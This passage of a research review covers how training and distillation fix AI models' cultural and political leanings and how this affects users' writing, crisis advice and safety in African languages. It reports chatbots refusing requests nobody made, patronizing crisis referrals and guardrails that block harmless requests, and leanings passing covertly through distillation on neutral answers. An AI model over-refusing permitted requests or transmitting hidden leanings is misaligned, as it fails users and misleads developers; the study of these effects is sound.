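After SFT on Republican answers only, Llama still leaned Republican when 60% of the DPO comparisons favoured the Democratic answer. It was roughly neutral at 70% and leaned Democratic at 80%. To undo a strong leaning with DPO, a developer would therefore need a panel that clearly leaned the other way, and would have to know how far it needed to lean.

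GRPO could not move that Republican version, even when it rewarded only Democratic answers. GRPO learns from differences among a model's answers, so it cannot learn from a model that always writes the same one. Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were often worse at removing a leaning than either method alone, though results varied between models. With SFT, DPO and GRPO in that order, four of the 11 Llama versions, five of the Qwen versions and eight of the OLMo versions never reached an even split, whatever the final data.

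A model's leaning was also easier to reverse if later training had changed it. The researchers fine-tuned each model on just 40 example answers from the group it did not favour. Among Qwen models that had started with a clear leaning, this flipped 20% of the answers if later training had kept that leaning and 55% if it had changed it. Many organisations fine-tune open models for their own purposes, so they could weaken a developer's correction without intending to.

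### Leanings passed from one model to another

Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, a practice called distillation. This is one reason a model can acquire opinions that none of its own raters hold. Liu and colleagues tested whether this happens even when the answers have nothing to do with opinions. They took pairs of Llama models that leaned towards opposite groups and had each answer 5,000 questions on general knowledge, everyday reasoning or school mathematics. They then trained three smaller models on those answers and gave them the opinion questions.

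The smaller models took on a little of the leaning. On covered questions, the original pairs differed by an average of 63 points in their agreement with the two groups. The models trained on their answers differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, or about 2% to 9% of the original gap. The effect also appeared in models from other families and with mathematics, where the answers were free text, so a general habit of choosing option 1 is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

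An effect this small would be hard to notice in a conversation. But the experiment used only 5,000 answers on neutral subjects, whereas developers train on far more answers, usually including advice. WildChat and Alpaca suggest that if a national project collects local preference data but uses a foreign model to write its example answers, the foreign model's positions will enter the training data directly, in the text of those answers.

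### What changing the raters achieves

The obvious remedy for an imported specification is to hire raters from the target society, and a few studies have tested something similar. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Everyone rated answers from the same pool, written by a model without safety training in response to prompts about gender. The study then used DPO to train separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters.

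The choice of raters had a modest effect. Models trained on ratings from liberals did 5.0 points better on emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservatives. The difference was 4.7 points between White and Black raters, and 3.4 points between women and men on toxicity. One likely reason the effect was modest is that people within each group disagreed a good deal. Agreement on toxicity within groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

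How the researchers handled the ratings mattered more. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than keeping only the majority's verdict on each answer. A developer who recruits a diverse panel and then takes a majority vote may therefore lose much of the benefit. But Ali and colleagues did not train separate American and German models, so the study can't show how much a rater's country matters.

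*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tests how well models reproduce the values of different countries' populations before and after preference training with DPO and GRPO, using one dataset of human preferences and one of AI preferences. The training often changed the models' answers considerably, but it did not consistently improve accuracy or balance between countries. Whether the preferences came from humans or AI made some difference, but not enough to change that result. Neither dataset came from raters chosen to represent a particular society, so the result is evidence against relying on general preference data and only indirect evidence against hiring local raters.

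Local raters can still change a model's position if the candidate answers differ in the values at stake and the training method lets the model move. The change can be large, as with the 53-point shift on immigration. But ordinary preference data seldom contain answers that differ in this way, and a strong penalty for drift keeps the model close to where it started. Under those conditions, new raters come too late to set the model's position, and their preferences provide too weak a signal to reverse it.

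Developers can intervene earlier, in the example answers, but removing unwanted ones may not be enough. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, another 2026 update, reports that filtering undesirable behaviour out of SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. Adding examples of the desired behaviour has worked better. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing chosen traits and then on artificial conversations displaying them. The traits also appeared in situations unlike those in training. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test with the values of a particular society.

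Apart from Gemini, nearly all the models in these training experiments are open and have at most 14 billion parameters. Larger models might be easier to correct, because they can represent more points of view, or harder, because they learn more in pretraining. One hint that they are harder comes from Christian and colleagues' comparison of finished Llama and Gemma models of many sizes, in which the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with size.

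## What happens to users: writing, health and safety advice

A model's leanings matter to users only if they change what people write, decide or do, and researchers have studied these effects much less than models' answers. The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment on writing. For health and safety advice, most of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers send test messages to chatbots, and from interviews with Americans.

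### The same suggestions for Indian and American writers

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All had lived in one country their whole lives. Each wrote at least 50 words in English on four subjects: a favourite food, a favourite public figure, a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

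The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o, while the rest wrote unaided. When a writer paused, a suggestion of up to ten words appeared in grey after the cursor. The writer could press one key to accept it or keep typing to ignore it.

With the suggestions, the average time per task fell 35% for Indians, from 278 seconds to 180, and 30% for Americans, from 232 seconds to 161. The two reductions did not differ significantly.

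Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because Indians accepted more suggestions to get a similar result (25% of those they saw in a typical task, compared with 19% for Americans). Indians also scored lower when the researchers divided writing speed by the number of accepted suggestions. But this measure includes the speed people would have had without suggestions, and Indians took longer without them. Suppose two people write 0.30 and 0.25 words per second unaided, and each gains 0.10 words per second by accepting five suggestions. The first scores 0.08 per suggestion and the second 0.07, although both gained the same amount. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the suggestions helped Indians less.

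The finding that Indians had to correct the suggestions more often has a similar problem. They changed at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. The researchers report this difference as highly significant, but their test treats 100 resamplings of the same data as 100 independent results. With 144 Indian tasks and 116 American ones, a 4-point gap could easily be chance.

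### Whose style moved

The evidence that the suggestions changed people's style is stronger. Agarwal and colleagues used an OpenAI model to turn each essay into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then compared essays on the same subject. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 when both groups wrote unaided and 0.54 when both had suggestions.

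They also trained a simple classifier to guess a writer's country. It was right 90.6% of the time for unaided essays and 83.5% for assisted ones. On the leave-request emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Guessing "Indian" every time would have scored about 55%. These emails gave people little reason to mention dishes or festivals, so the suggestions probably changed the phrasing as well as the subject matter. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 65 assisted emails.

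Two groups that take text from the same source will become more alike. To find out which group had moved, the researchers compared Indians who wrote with suggestions to Americans who wrote without them, and then swapped the groups. Suggestions brought the Indians' essays closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans' essays closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small, and part of the difference between them may arise because Indians used more of the suggested text, which made up 53% of their essays and 42% of the Americans'.

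Other results support the conclusion that the drift was mainly towards American writing. Without suggestions, Indians used a less varied vocabulary than Americans. The suggestions raised the variety of the Indians' vocabulary to about the Americans' level and left the Americans' unchanged. Better grammar does not appear to explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

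The first food GPT-4o suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most people ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they had in mind. Five of the 36 assisted Indians chose Christmas, compared with three of the 24 unaided ones, almost the same proportion. Sushi appeared in three assisted essays and no unaided ones, but these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

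The change was easier to see in how people described their own customs. One unaided writer described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. An assisted writer also mentioned lamps, but added family gatherings, gifts and a time of happiness and warmth, details that would fit almost any holiday. An unaided essay on biryani named a regional style and the pickle and chutney that go with it, while an assisted one praised the dish's rich flavours. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the pattern, so the examples do not show how common it was.

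It is harder to say whether this harmed anyone, because the experiment measured speed and style, not whether writers or their readers liked the results. An Indian employee might welcome American phrasing in an email to an American manager, but the same phrasing could seem too familiar to an Indian manager.

GPT-4o could produce Indian suggestions once the writer's text supplied an Indian context, so the problem was its default more than a lack of knowledge. A chatbot user can correct a default by explaining where they live and what they want, but someone using autocomplete in an email program usually can't give the model instructions.

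### What "seek professional help" assumes

Chatbots commonly respond to signs of a mental health crisis by telling the user to contact a helpline or a professional. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires chatbot operators to refer users to crisis hotlines if they express suicidal thoughts. A company that builds one system for all its users could apply that rule in countries whose legislators never considered it.

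Advice to contact a service assumes that the service exists, that the user can reach and afford it, and that contacting it is safe. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) cites figures showing that nearly half of the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 inhabitants. Sub-Saharan Africa has fewer than one per 500,000. At one per 500,000, a psychiatrist who saw ten patients a day for 250 days a year would have 2,500 appointments a year, enough for one person in 200 to have one visit.

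This is the same kind of circumstance mismatch as in the invented clinic example. The figures overstate the problem somewhat, because nurses, family doctors and trained volunteers also help people in a crisis, and a country with few psychiatrists may have a good helpline. But the figures still suggest that a reply mentioning only a psychiatrist or therapist will often be useless.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how people experience such replies. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. All the participants lived in the United States, so the study shows how the rule works in a society it was presumably written for.

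Even there, users' openness to a referral depended on their access to care. One man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided that it had been right. Another user avoided the national crisis line, 988, because she feared for her privacy and thought a call could bring the police to someone's home. A third felt patronized by advice to see a doctor because he already knew that doctors existed.

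The professionals mostly defended referrals. They argued that a model can't observe the person or predict how they will take its words, so sending them to a human is the least dangerous choice. They also recognized that getting only a phone number can feel like being hung up on. One suggested offering both a phone line and a text line and asking which the person would be more likely to use. A model could do this in any country with more than one service.

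In the survey, professionals and users rated a set of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The professionals' average was 4.07 and the users' was 3.64, both close to the neutral point of 4. The researchers took most of the refusals from online complaints, so the ratings probably make refusals look worse than they usually are. The interviews with six users can show how a referral goes wrong, but six people are too few to estimate how often that happens.

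The law can make a referral riskier in some places. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), another American study of people who turned to AI in a crisis, notes that self-harm is not illegal in the United States and calls for research in other countries. Where self-harm is illegal, a user who follows advice to call the emergency services might draw police attention. The study did not observe this risk, which is an inference from the law.

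### Whether the helpline number works

It is easier to check whether a chatbot gives the right emergency number than to measure the effect of a referral. In the most direct audit, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski sent increasingly alarming messages to 29 chatbots. According to Scienceline, a science news site, 24 were intended for mental health care and five were general models, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that most of the chatbots gave emergency numbers for the United States. Even after the researchers told them where the user was, only just over half gave the right number.

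The audit found that many chatbots defaulted to the wrong country, and that a large share failed to give the right number even when told the country. *A Framework for Evaluating Appropriateness, Trustworthiness, and Safety* (2024) describes an older test of two chatbots that found both faults. The chatbots offered American resources to users who gave no location. When users did give one, the chatbots tried to name local services, but the numbers were unreliable. For example, one reply presented the general phone number of a mental health centre in Shanghai as a 24-hour helpline.

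In a larger audit, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues noted that models commonly gave American contact details even though the tests took place outside the United States. They did not count how often this happened. They sent 2,044 messages, about 40% of which suggested a crisis, to five models three times each, and had GPT-4o mini score the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

The models received only the user's words, so they could not know which country the user was in. GPT-5 nano often handled this sensibly by listing helplines for several regions. By contrast, a sample reply in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) gives numbers for the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom and tells everyone else to contact their local emergency services. Someone in Kenya or India given that reply would have to find the number on their own.

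The same audit also contains evidence of successful transfer. The judge rated between 0.26% and 2.79% of each model's replies as harmful, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, had the second-highest average score of the five. Evidently, American models are not the only ones that can recognize a crisis and respond carefully. But the judge is less reliable than a human expert. Its scores were within one point of human experts' scores 84% of the time, while two experts were that close 95% of the time.

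A finished product can do better than a model tested without any information about the user. Robert Hart (2025), writing in The Verge, told several popular chatbots about thoughts of self-harm and asked for a crisis line. ChatGPT and Gemini immediately gave correct numbers for the country Hart was in. When Hart used software to make the connection appear to come from another country, they gave suitable numbers for that country, presumably because the apps estimated location from the connection. One journalist's test can't establish how reliably they do this, but it shows that chatbots don't have to default to American numbers.

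Developers can also send users to an outside directory instead of relying on a model's memory. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* describes an app called Ash that does this with Find a Helpline, a directory of crisis services. After choosing a country, a user saw at least three options and whether each was currently available. But if the directory goes offline, the app's crisis support does too. Another app, Youper, provided shortened web links, most of which failed. The one that worked led to Wikipedia's list of crisis lines.

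Training a model for one society does not remove the need for such checks. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, G and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a Tamil model that the team built from scratch. A volunteer wrote messages expressing distress to test its replies, yet the team still warns people not to rely on it for crisis advice. Tamil speakers can also ask for help in English or in Tanglish (Tamil typed in Latin letters, often mixed with English). During a four-day public trial, an AI annotator classified 45% of visitors' messages as Tanglish, 37% as English and only 13% as Tamil script. A model tested only in Tamil script could fail to recognise many calls for help.

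In the audits, chatbots gave test accounts the wrong phone numbers. The audits did not track anyone who called one, so the harm to users is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because someone in a crisis who reaches a dead line may not try another.

### A sound rule in a language the model handles badly

A model can also give bad advice when its rule suits the target society but it can't apply that rule in the local language. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to separate this problem from that of an unsuitable rule. It tests how models handle harmful and harmless requests in English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba.

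The researchers had the model Grok 3 invent situations set in particular African countries and write two harmless and two harmful requests for each. Native speakers checked the situations and labelled the requests, and reviewers corrected machine translations into the African languages. Each request therefore exists in English and in a local language, with the same local setting. If a model handles the English version well but the local-language version badly, the likely cause is language, not a disagreement about what is harmful.

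GPT-5.6 Sol scored the models' replies from 0 to 100. The table gives each model's scores for safety and language quality.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
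| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna scored 2 points lower on safety outside English, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, scored 44 points lower. The judge may favour Luna, since OpenAI made both, but that would not easily explain Luna's small gap between languages. For the best model, safety training carried over almost completely to ten languages that developers have often neglected. People who use small free models, perhaps because they have old phones or little money, may get much worse protection.

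Counting refusals would hide part of this failure. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their replies were garbled or incomplete. A test for dangerous assistance would count such replies as safe. But a model that can't write a coherent sentence in Wolof will also fail a Wolof speaker who asks a harmless question or needs help in a crisis.

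Many companies also use guardrail models, which screen messages to block harmful ones. In African languages, some of these models mostly let harmful requests through, while others mostly flagged harmless ones. When harmless requests are blocked, people lose access to ordinary help because of the language they write in.

More data should be able to fix a failure of this kind, because the rule itself does not need to change. Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, improved from 75.5 to 86.8 out of 100 at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in African languages after fine-tuning on the new requests and suitable replies. The same training improved another model mainly in English, so extra examples do not work equally well for every model.

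### Harms missing from the list

Safety tests usually start from a list of harms, and developers write test requests for each category on it. Better translation of those requests can't add a harm that the list leaves out. Azime and colleagues started with an existing benchmark and the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, then consulted two experts on AI ethics in Africa and expanded the categories. They think existing multilingual tests may neglect local ethnic tensions, political grievances, conflicts between communities, and problems with access to schooling and health care.

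If a developer's list of protected groups included race and religion but not caste, its testers would have no reason to write requests about caste. The model could then pass every test while repeating insulting stereotypes about Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. Translating the tests into Hindi would not reveal the problem, because the translated tests still would not cover caste.

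The African results are limited evidence that models have trouble with the added categories. The best commercial models scored only about 59 out of 100 when choosing which of ten kinds of harm a request involved. They often did worst on two broad categories called systematic risk and ethical risk. But many requests fit several categories, and models did poorly on the task in English too, so the low scores may reflect unclear boundaries between categories as much as ignorance of African concerns.

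A list can also treat something as dangerous when the user considers it ordinary. Tang and colleagues interviewed an American who used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide. While she was working out how to use a prayer in a ritual, the chatbot told her it couldn't break curses for her, which she hadn't asked it to do. She found this insulting and blamed Western assumptions about religion. This is one person's account, and the cause may have been an inaccurate filter. But if the developer did intend to discourage such conversations, a more accurate filter would have refused her more consistently.

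### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

Some of these problems are easier to manage when a model advises a professional instead of the patient. Penda Health, a company founded in Nairobi, runs licensed medical centres that provide primary and urgent care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how the company gradually introduced software to support its clinicians.

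Penda began with decision trees built into its electronic medical records, which reminded clinicians what to do for some common conditions. These fixed rules could not cover the variety of patients a clinician sees in a day. In February 2024 the company introduced the first version of AI Consult, an assistant based on a language model. Penda audited 100 randomly selected cases from the assistant's early use and found some improvements in care after clinicians received its feedback. This gave Penda's quality team enough confidence to develop and test the system further.

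An audit of that size can find common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. If the assistant made a dangerous mistake in one case in 500, a random sample of 100 would contain no example of it about 82% of the time. The organisation was also checking its own product. The audit was a reasonable basis for continuing the trial, but it could not establish that the assistant was safe.

The way Penda used the model probably matters as much as the model. A clinician in Nairobi knows which tests the centre can run, which drugs are in stock and how far the patient has to travel, and can disregard a suggestion that doesn't fit these facts. Penda also built the assistant into a service that already had licensed staff, electronic records and a team responsible for quality. A good result there would not show that the same model gives good advice to patients who consult it alone, because no clinician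 would see an unsuitable answer before the patient acted on it.

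## Adapting a model to a society, and the dispute over how far to go

Most users have no clinician to catch an unsuitable answer, so developers and governments try to change the model instead. Methods range from adding a sentence to the prompt, which takes almost no effort, to building a new national model. So far, the easier methods have barely changed models' values, and several national models have kept the leanings of the foreign models their developers started from. People also disagree about whether a model should adopt a society's values at all.

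### Telling the model about the country

For *PLURAL*, researchers at Cornell University told Llama 3.1 8B that the user was from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe. They then compared the values in the model's advice with published cultural scores for that country, on a scale from 1 to 7. Naming the country reduced the average error by only 1.4% to 6.3%, which could be chance.

They also put the country's scores into the prompt. Although these were the same scores they used to mark the model, it often did no better than with no information about the user. The wording may be partly responsible, because they told the model it could use the scores without telling it to do so. A larger model might also be better at turning a score for assertiveness into advice.

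*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested six models made for India and six general ones on the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. Telling the general models to answer as an average person in India moved them about 20% closer to India's position. The same instruction moved the Indian-made models only 6% closer. Asking in Hindi moved the Indian-made models 18% closer, but mostly because it moved them towards the United States, which lies in roughly the same direction.

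Knowing a user's country still helps a model give relevant facts, such as crisis lines and laws, but these tests suggest that naming the country does little to change which outcomes the model prefers.

### Training on local preferences

A more expensive method is to train a model on local people's judgements. *CARE* contains 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and 31,700 answers, which native speakers rated from 1 to 10. Many of the questions about manners and everyday assumptions came from native speakers who had lived abroad and searched social media for posts about culture shock. *CARE* used DPO to train four small models on the best and worst answers to each question. The table shows average scores on 150 new questions per culture, before and after training.

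| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every average rose, and the local data worked better than general preference datasets 3 to 17 times as large. The researchers conclude that models with a stronger start benefit more. Mistral fits that pattern, but Llama started well behind Qwen and Gemma and gained more than either in all three languages.

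The training probably taught local knowledge more than contested values. When additional native speakers rated a sample of the answers, their agreement with the original raters was between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect. By comparison, agreement on toxicity within the American and German social groups described earlier was at most 0.44. The native speakers probably agreed so closely because they were judging whether an answer got a proverb or a custom right. There were also few raters, with only two doing the main ratings for the whole Arab world.

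Oh and colleagues worked with more divided opinions, the PRISM ratings from seven countries. Their method, Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization, starts from a general reward model and looks for comparisons where a country's raters disagree with it. Training on those alone had produced reward models that mostly reversed the general one. The new method therefore gives a comparison less weight the more confidently the general model disagrees with the local rater:

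weight = min(1, exp((r_preferred − r_rejected) / β))

Here the r values are the general model's scores for the answers that the local rater preferred and rejected, and β controls how steeply the weight falls. Suppose β is 1 and a local rater prefers the uncle answer to the calm refusal. If the general model gives the refusal a 60% chance of winning, the comparison has a weight of 0.67. If it gives the refusal a 90% chance, the weight is 0.11.

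With the OpenAssistant reward model, the new method averaged 63.4% accuracy on local raters, compared with 62.1% for ordinary local training. With the newer Tulu 3 model, the method's best version reached 63.0%, compared with 62.9%. The method can save data, since the OpenAssistant version needed only about half of the comparisons. In a separate test on opinion polls, similarity to national answers rose from 83.0% to 89.7%, but the researchers reported only four countries. They said they left out New Zealand and Israel because ordinary training had done better there.

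The weighting is a compromise between local and general preferences. Oh and colleagues want to keep extreme views from dominating a country's model, and they stress that the weights don't sort preferences into good and bad. But a harmless difference over marriage and a wish to see a minority insulted get the same reduced weight if both conflict equally strongly with the general model's preferences. The people whose values differ most from the general model's therefore have the least influence on their own country's model.

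Preference data may also contain little about values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons that PRISM's raters wrote in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with an answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% accuracy.

### Turning a survey into training data

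*PLURAL* converts existing survey answers about people's values into preference data. The answers come from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. The researchers kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing, and dropped 18 other groups on matters such as whether elections are fair or how often someone attends religious services.

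For the first release, the researchers sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. For each of 41 groups of survey questions, a language model read a person's details and answers. It then wrote five requests for advice that such a person might send, each with one reply that fitted the answers and one that opposed them. The researchers report about 500,000 comparisons, but 2,000 people with five comparisons for each of 41 groups would make 410,000.

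In one comparison based on a Brazilian survey respondent, a woman in her fifties, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises the worker to protect her job and complain through official channels. The rejected one urges her to stand with her coworkers. The respondent never saw either reply, and a model inferred which one she would prefer.

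That inference may often be wrong. Yao and colleagues had more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore fill in a values questionnaire, then rank the values that mattered to them in particular situations. A person's questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers used a different questionnaire from PLURAL's, and a model had to translate the rankings into the questionnaire's categories, which adds noise. Errors about individuals may also partly cancel out across 100 people. Still, knowing someone's survey answer about authority does little to help predict what they would do in a particular quarrel with a manager.

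PLURAL trained a separate copy of Llama for each of the five countries, using about 18,000 comparisons per country. It measured success with GLOBE, a study that scored 62 societies on nine dimensions, including assertiveness, respect for hierarchy and planning for the future. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers on the same dimensions. The table shows how far the models' scores were from India's.

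| Training data | Average error (points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
| About 5,000 comparisons based on invented Indian personas | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| About 5,000 comparisons based on Indian survey answers | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| All the comparisons based on Indian survey answers | 0.943 | 27.7% |

Real survey answers clearly worked better than invented personas. Across the five countries, the reduction in error ranged from 15.7% in Japan to 27.7% in India. The paper's abstract describes the 27.7% as a gain over strong baselines, but it is a gain over the original Llama with no cultural information. Training on the Community Alignment data moderately improved results for India but not for Brazil. When the researchers repeated the Brazilian test with two Qwen models, the error fell by 6.7% and 6.0%.

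### How much of the gain belongs to each country

The five trained models ended up very similar. The countries' GLOBE profiles differ from one another by an average of 0.494 points, but the models differ by only 0.089, about 18% as much. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies preserved more of the difference, up to 30%.

These figures imply that most of the improvement was not specific to a country. The Indian model's error against India's profile is 0.943. A model 0.089 points away from it, the average distance, would have an error of at most 1.032, which is still 21% better than the original Llama. So a model trained on Japanese or Zimbabwean answers would probably have shown most of the same 27.7% improvement against India's profile. Training may have moved all five models away from some tendency of the original, such as taking very firm positions.

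GLOBE is also an odd standard for a whole society. Its scores come from about 17,300 middle managers, who probably differ from farmers, students and the unemployed in their attitudes to ambition and hierarchy. The managers filled in a questionnaire, while an AI judge scored the models' advice, so part of the remaining error may come from comparing two kinds of measurement.

The researchers also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare the models' answers. Evaluators chose the new model's answer over the original Llama's 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result was too close to 50% to rule out chance. They chose the new model's answer over that of a model trained on Community Alignment 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil.

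Those percentages probably overstate the difference that users would notice. The evaluators saw only 36 of the 900 dilemmas, the ones where the two models' automatic scores differed most. This selection leaves out the many cases where the models' answers were similar, though it doesn't favour either model. The evaluators were also not typical of their countries. In India, 52 of the 68 were under 30 and 53 were men.

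The evaluators judged which answer was more typical of values commonly held in their country, but people may not want the typical answer themselves. One person in Japan wrote that society there prizes harmony, but that they personally care more about individual expression. The researchers also asked which answer better matched each evaluator's own values, but reported only the judgements about the country because they considered the sample too small to estimate a population's values from the personal judgements. The published results therefore can't show whether even these evaluators would have preferred the adapted model's advice.

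### Models built at home

Many governments want a model of their own. Didenko and colleagues describe state-funded "sovereign" models and national rules that increasingly require developers to audit a model's values and adapt them to local norms. A country that builds a model can choose the training text, example answers and raters, so in principle it has more control than any prompt would give it.

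The Indian models in *Fluent but Foreign* reflected Indian opinion no better than the general ones. On the values map, the United States was closer to India than any of the six Indian models, so an average American would have represented Indian values better. Agarwal and colleagues also tested the models on 94 poll questions on which Indians and Americans differ. Three of the Indian models leaned significantly towards American answers, and the other three were roughly neutral.

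Training on Indian-language data didn't reliably add knowledge of India either. Four of the models could be compared with the foreign models they were built on. On questions about Indian culture, accuracy fell from 57% to 45% for Gajendra and from 57% to 52% for Airavata. The other two changed by 2 or 3 points, which is about one question out of 46.

The researchers then gave 115 Indians the same writing tasks as in the earlier experiment with GPT-4o. Some wrote with suggestions from Sarvam-M, the strongest of the Indian models, some with suggestions from GPT-4o, and some unaided. Sarvam-M's suggestions, like GPT-4o's, made people's writing more Western or made it present India as exotic. The unaided and GPT-4o groups are the same size as the Indian groups in the earlier experiment, so they may be the same people.

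Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to a shortage of text grounded in Indian culture, especially for pretraining. This fits the training experiments, in which models acquired many of their leanings before they were trained on comparisons between answers. But the result comes from models with at most 24 billion parameters, several of them fine-tuned from foreign models, so it doesn't show how a large model trained mainly on Indian text would answer.

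China has had the means to train large models from the start, but the evidence conflicts on whether its models reflect Chinese values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that all 20 models tested, including Chinese ones, answered two questionnaires about morality and values more like Americans than like Chinese people. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) concludes that American and Chinese models each reflect the values of the country that developed them.

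Both findings could be right. Suppose Americans average 80 on some scale, Chinese people 40, American models 90 and Chinese models 70. The Chinese models differ from the American ones in the expected direction but are still closer to Americans than to Chinese people. Developers can also push a model further. According to *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), DeepSeek filtered material reflecting specifically American views out of the training data for DeepSeek-V2, which then did worse on tests of American values. This does not prove that the model would score higher for Chinese values.

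*Made-in China, Thinking in America* suggests one reason the American tilt persists. On the morality questionnaire, the models and the Americans both put much more weight on caring for others and preventing harm than the Chinese participants did. Developers everywhere train models to be harmless, so a safety goal that sounds neutral may move a model towards American answers. This explanation may not account for the results on the other questionnaire.

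### The case against a single morality

In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2024), a researcher at IBM, argues that colonizers ruled by replacing local ideas of right and wrong with their own, which they presented as rational and universal. He thinks AI companies repeat this when they train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Few people object to these words, but the words don't specify who is helped or who decides what counts as harm. Raters can't settle these questions themselves, because their employers may withhold payment if they depart from instructions. OpenAI's early screening of contractors is a milder example of such control.

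As an alternative, Varshney draws on a distinction in Hindu thought between two kinds of duty. *Sādhāraṇa-dharma* applies to everyone and includes duties such as not harming living beings and telling the truth. *Viśeṣa-dharma* depends on a person's role, relationships and situation. A soldier may believe in non-harm and still kill an enemy in battle, and a doctor may believe in honesty and still lie to a patient to spare them a shock. People in this tradition learn such situational duties mostly from stories about similar dilemmas, while AI developers rely on explicit instructions.

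Varshney also proposes a technical design in which developers would release an open base model and communities would train small add-on sets of weights, called LoRA adapters, that express their values. An adapter costs far less to train than a whole model. A public library would store the adapters, and a controller would choose among them according to the request and the social setting. The charity Jacaranda Health has already done something simpler in East Africa by training Llama 2 on Swahili text and on local questions about health and farming.

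PLURAL's country models are adapters of this kind, and their similarity to one another suggests that adapters may be weaker than the proposal requires. But the poor results of prompting support Varshney's complaint that companies offer only superficial customization.

The controller raises a harder problem, because a developer who no longer claims that one morality is correct still has to decide whose morality applies to each user. When someone asks about a marriage their parents are arranging, the controller could load an adapter from the parents' religious community or one from young professionals in the user's city. Either choice may determine the answer before the model responds.

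To the objection that such openness could produce models that are dangerous or have no sense of right and wrong, Varshney replies by citing a 2023 argument that open models add negligible risk, then goes further and calls the objections paternalistic. The charge of paternalism is more convincing when applied to marriage advice than to weapons. The 2023 argument was about much weaker models than today's, so it needs to be made again for models that can do serious damage.

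### OpenAI's line between tone and facts

The opposing view is that some rules should hold in every society, whatever its customs. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) makes this view a policy. Governments have told the company that they want AI suited to their own countries, and few countries can build a leading model themselves. OpenAI therefore offers to adapt its models within limits.

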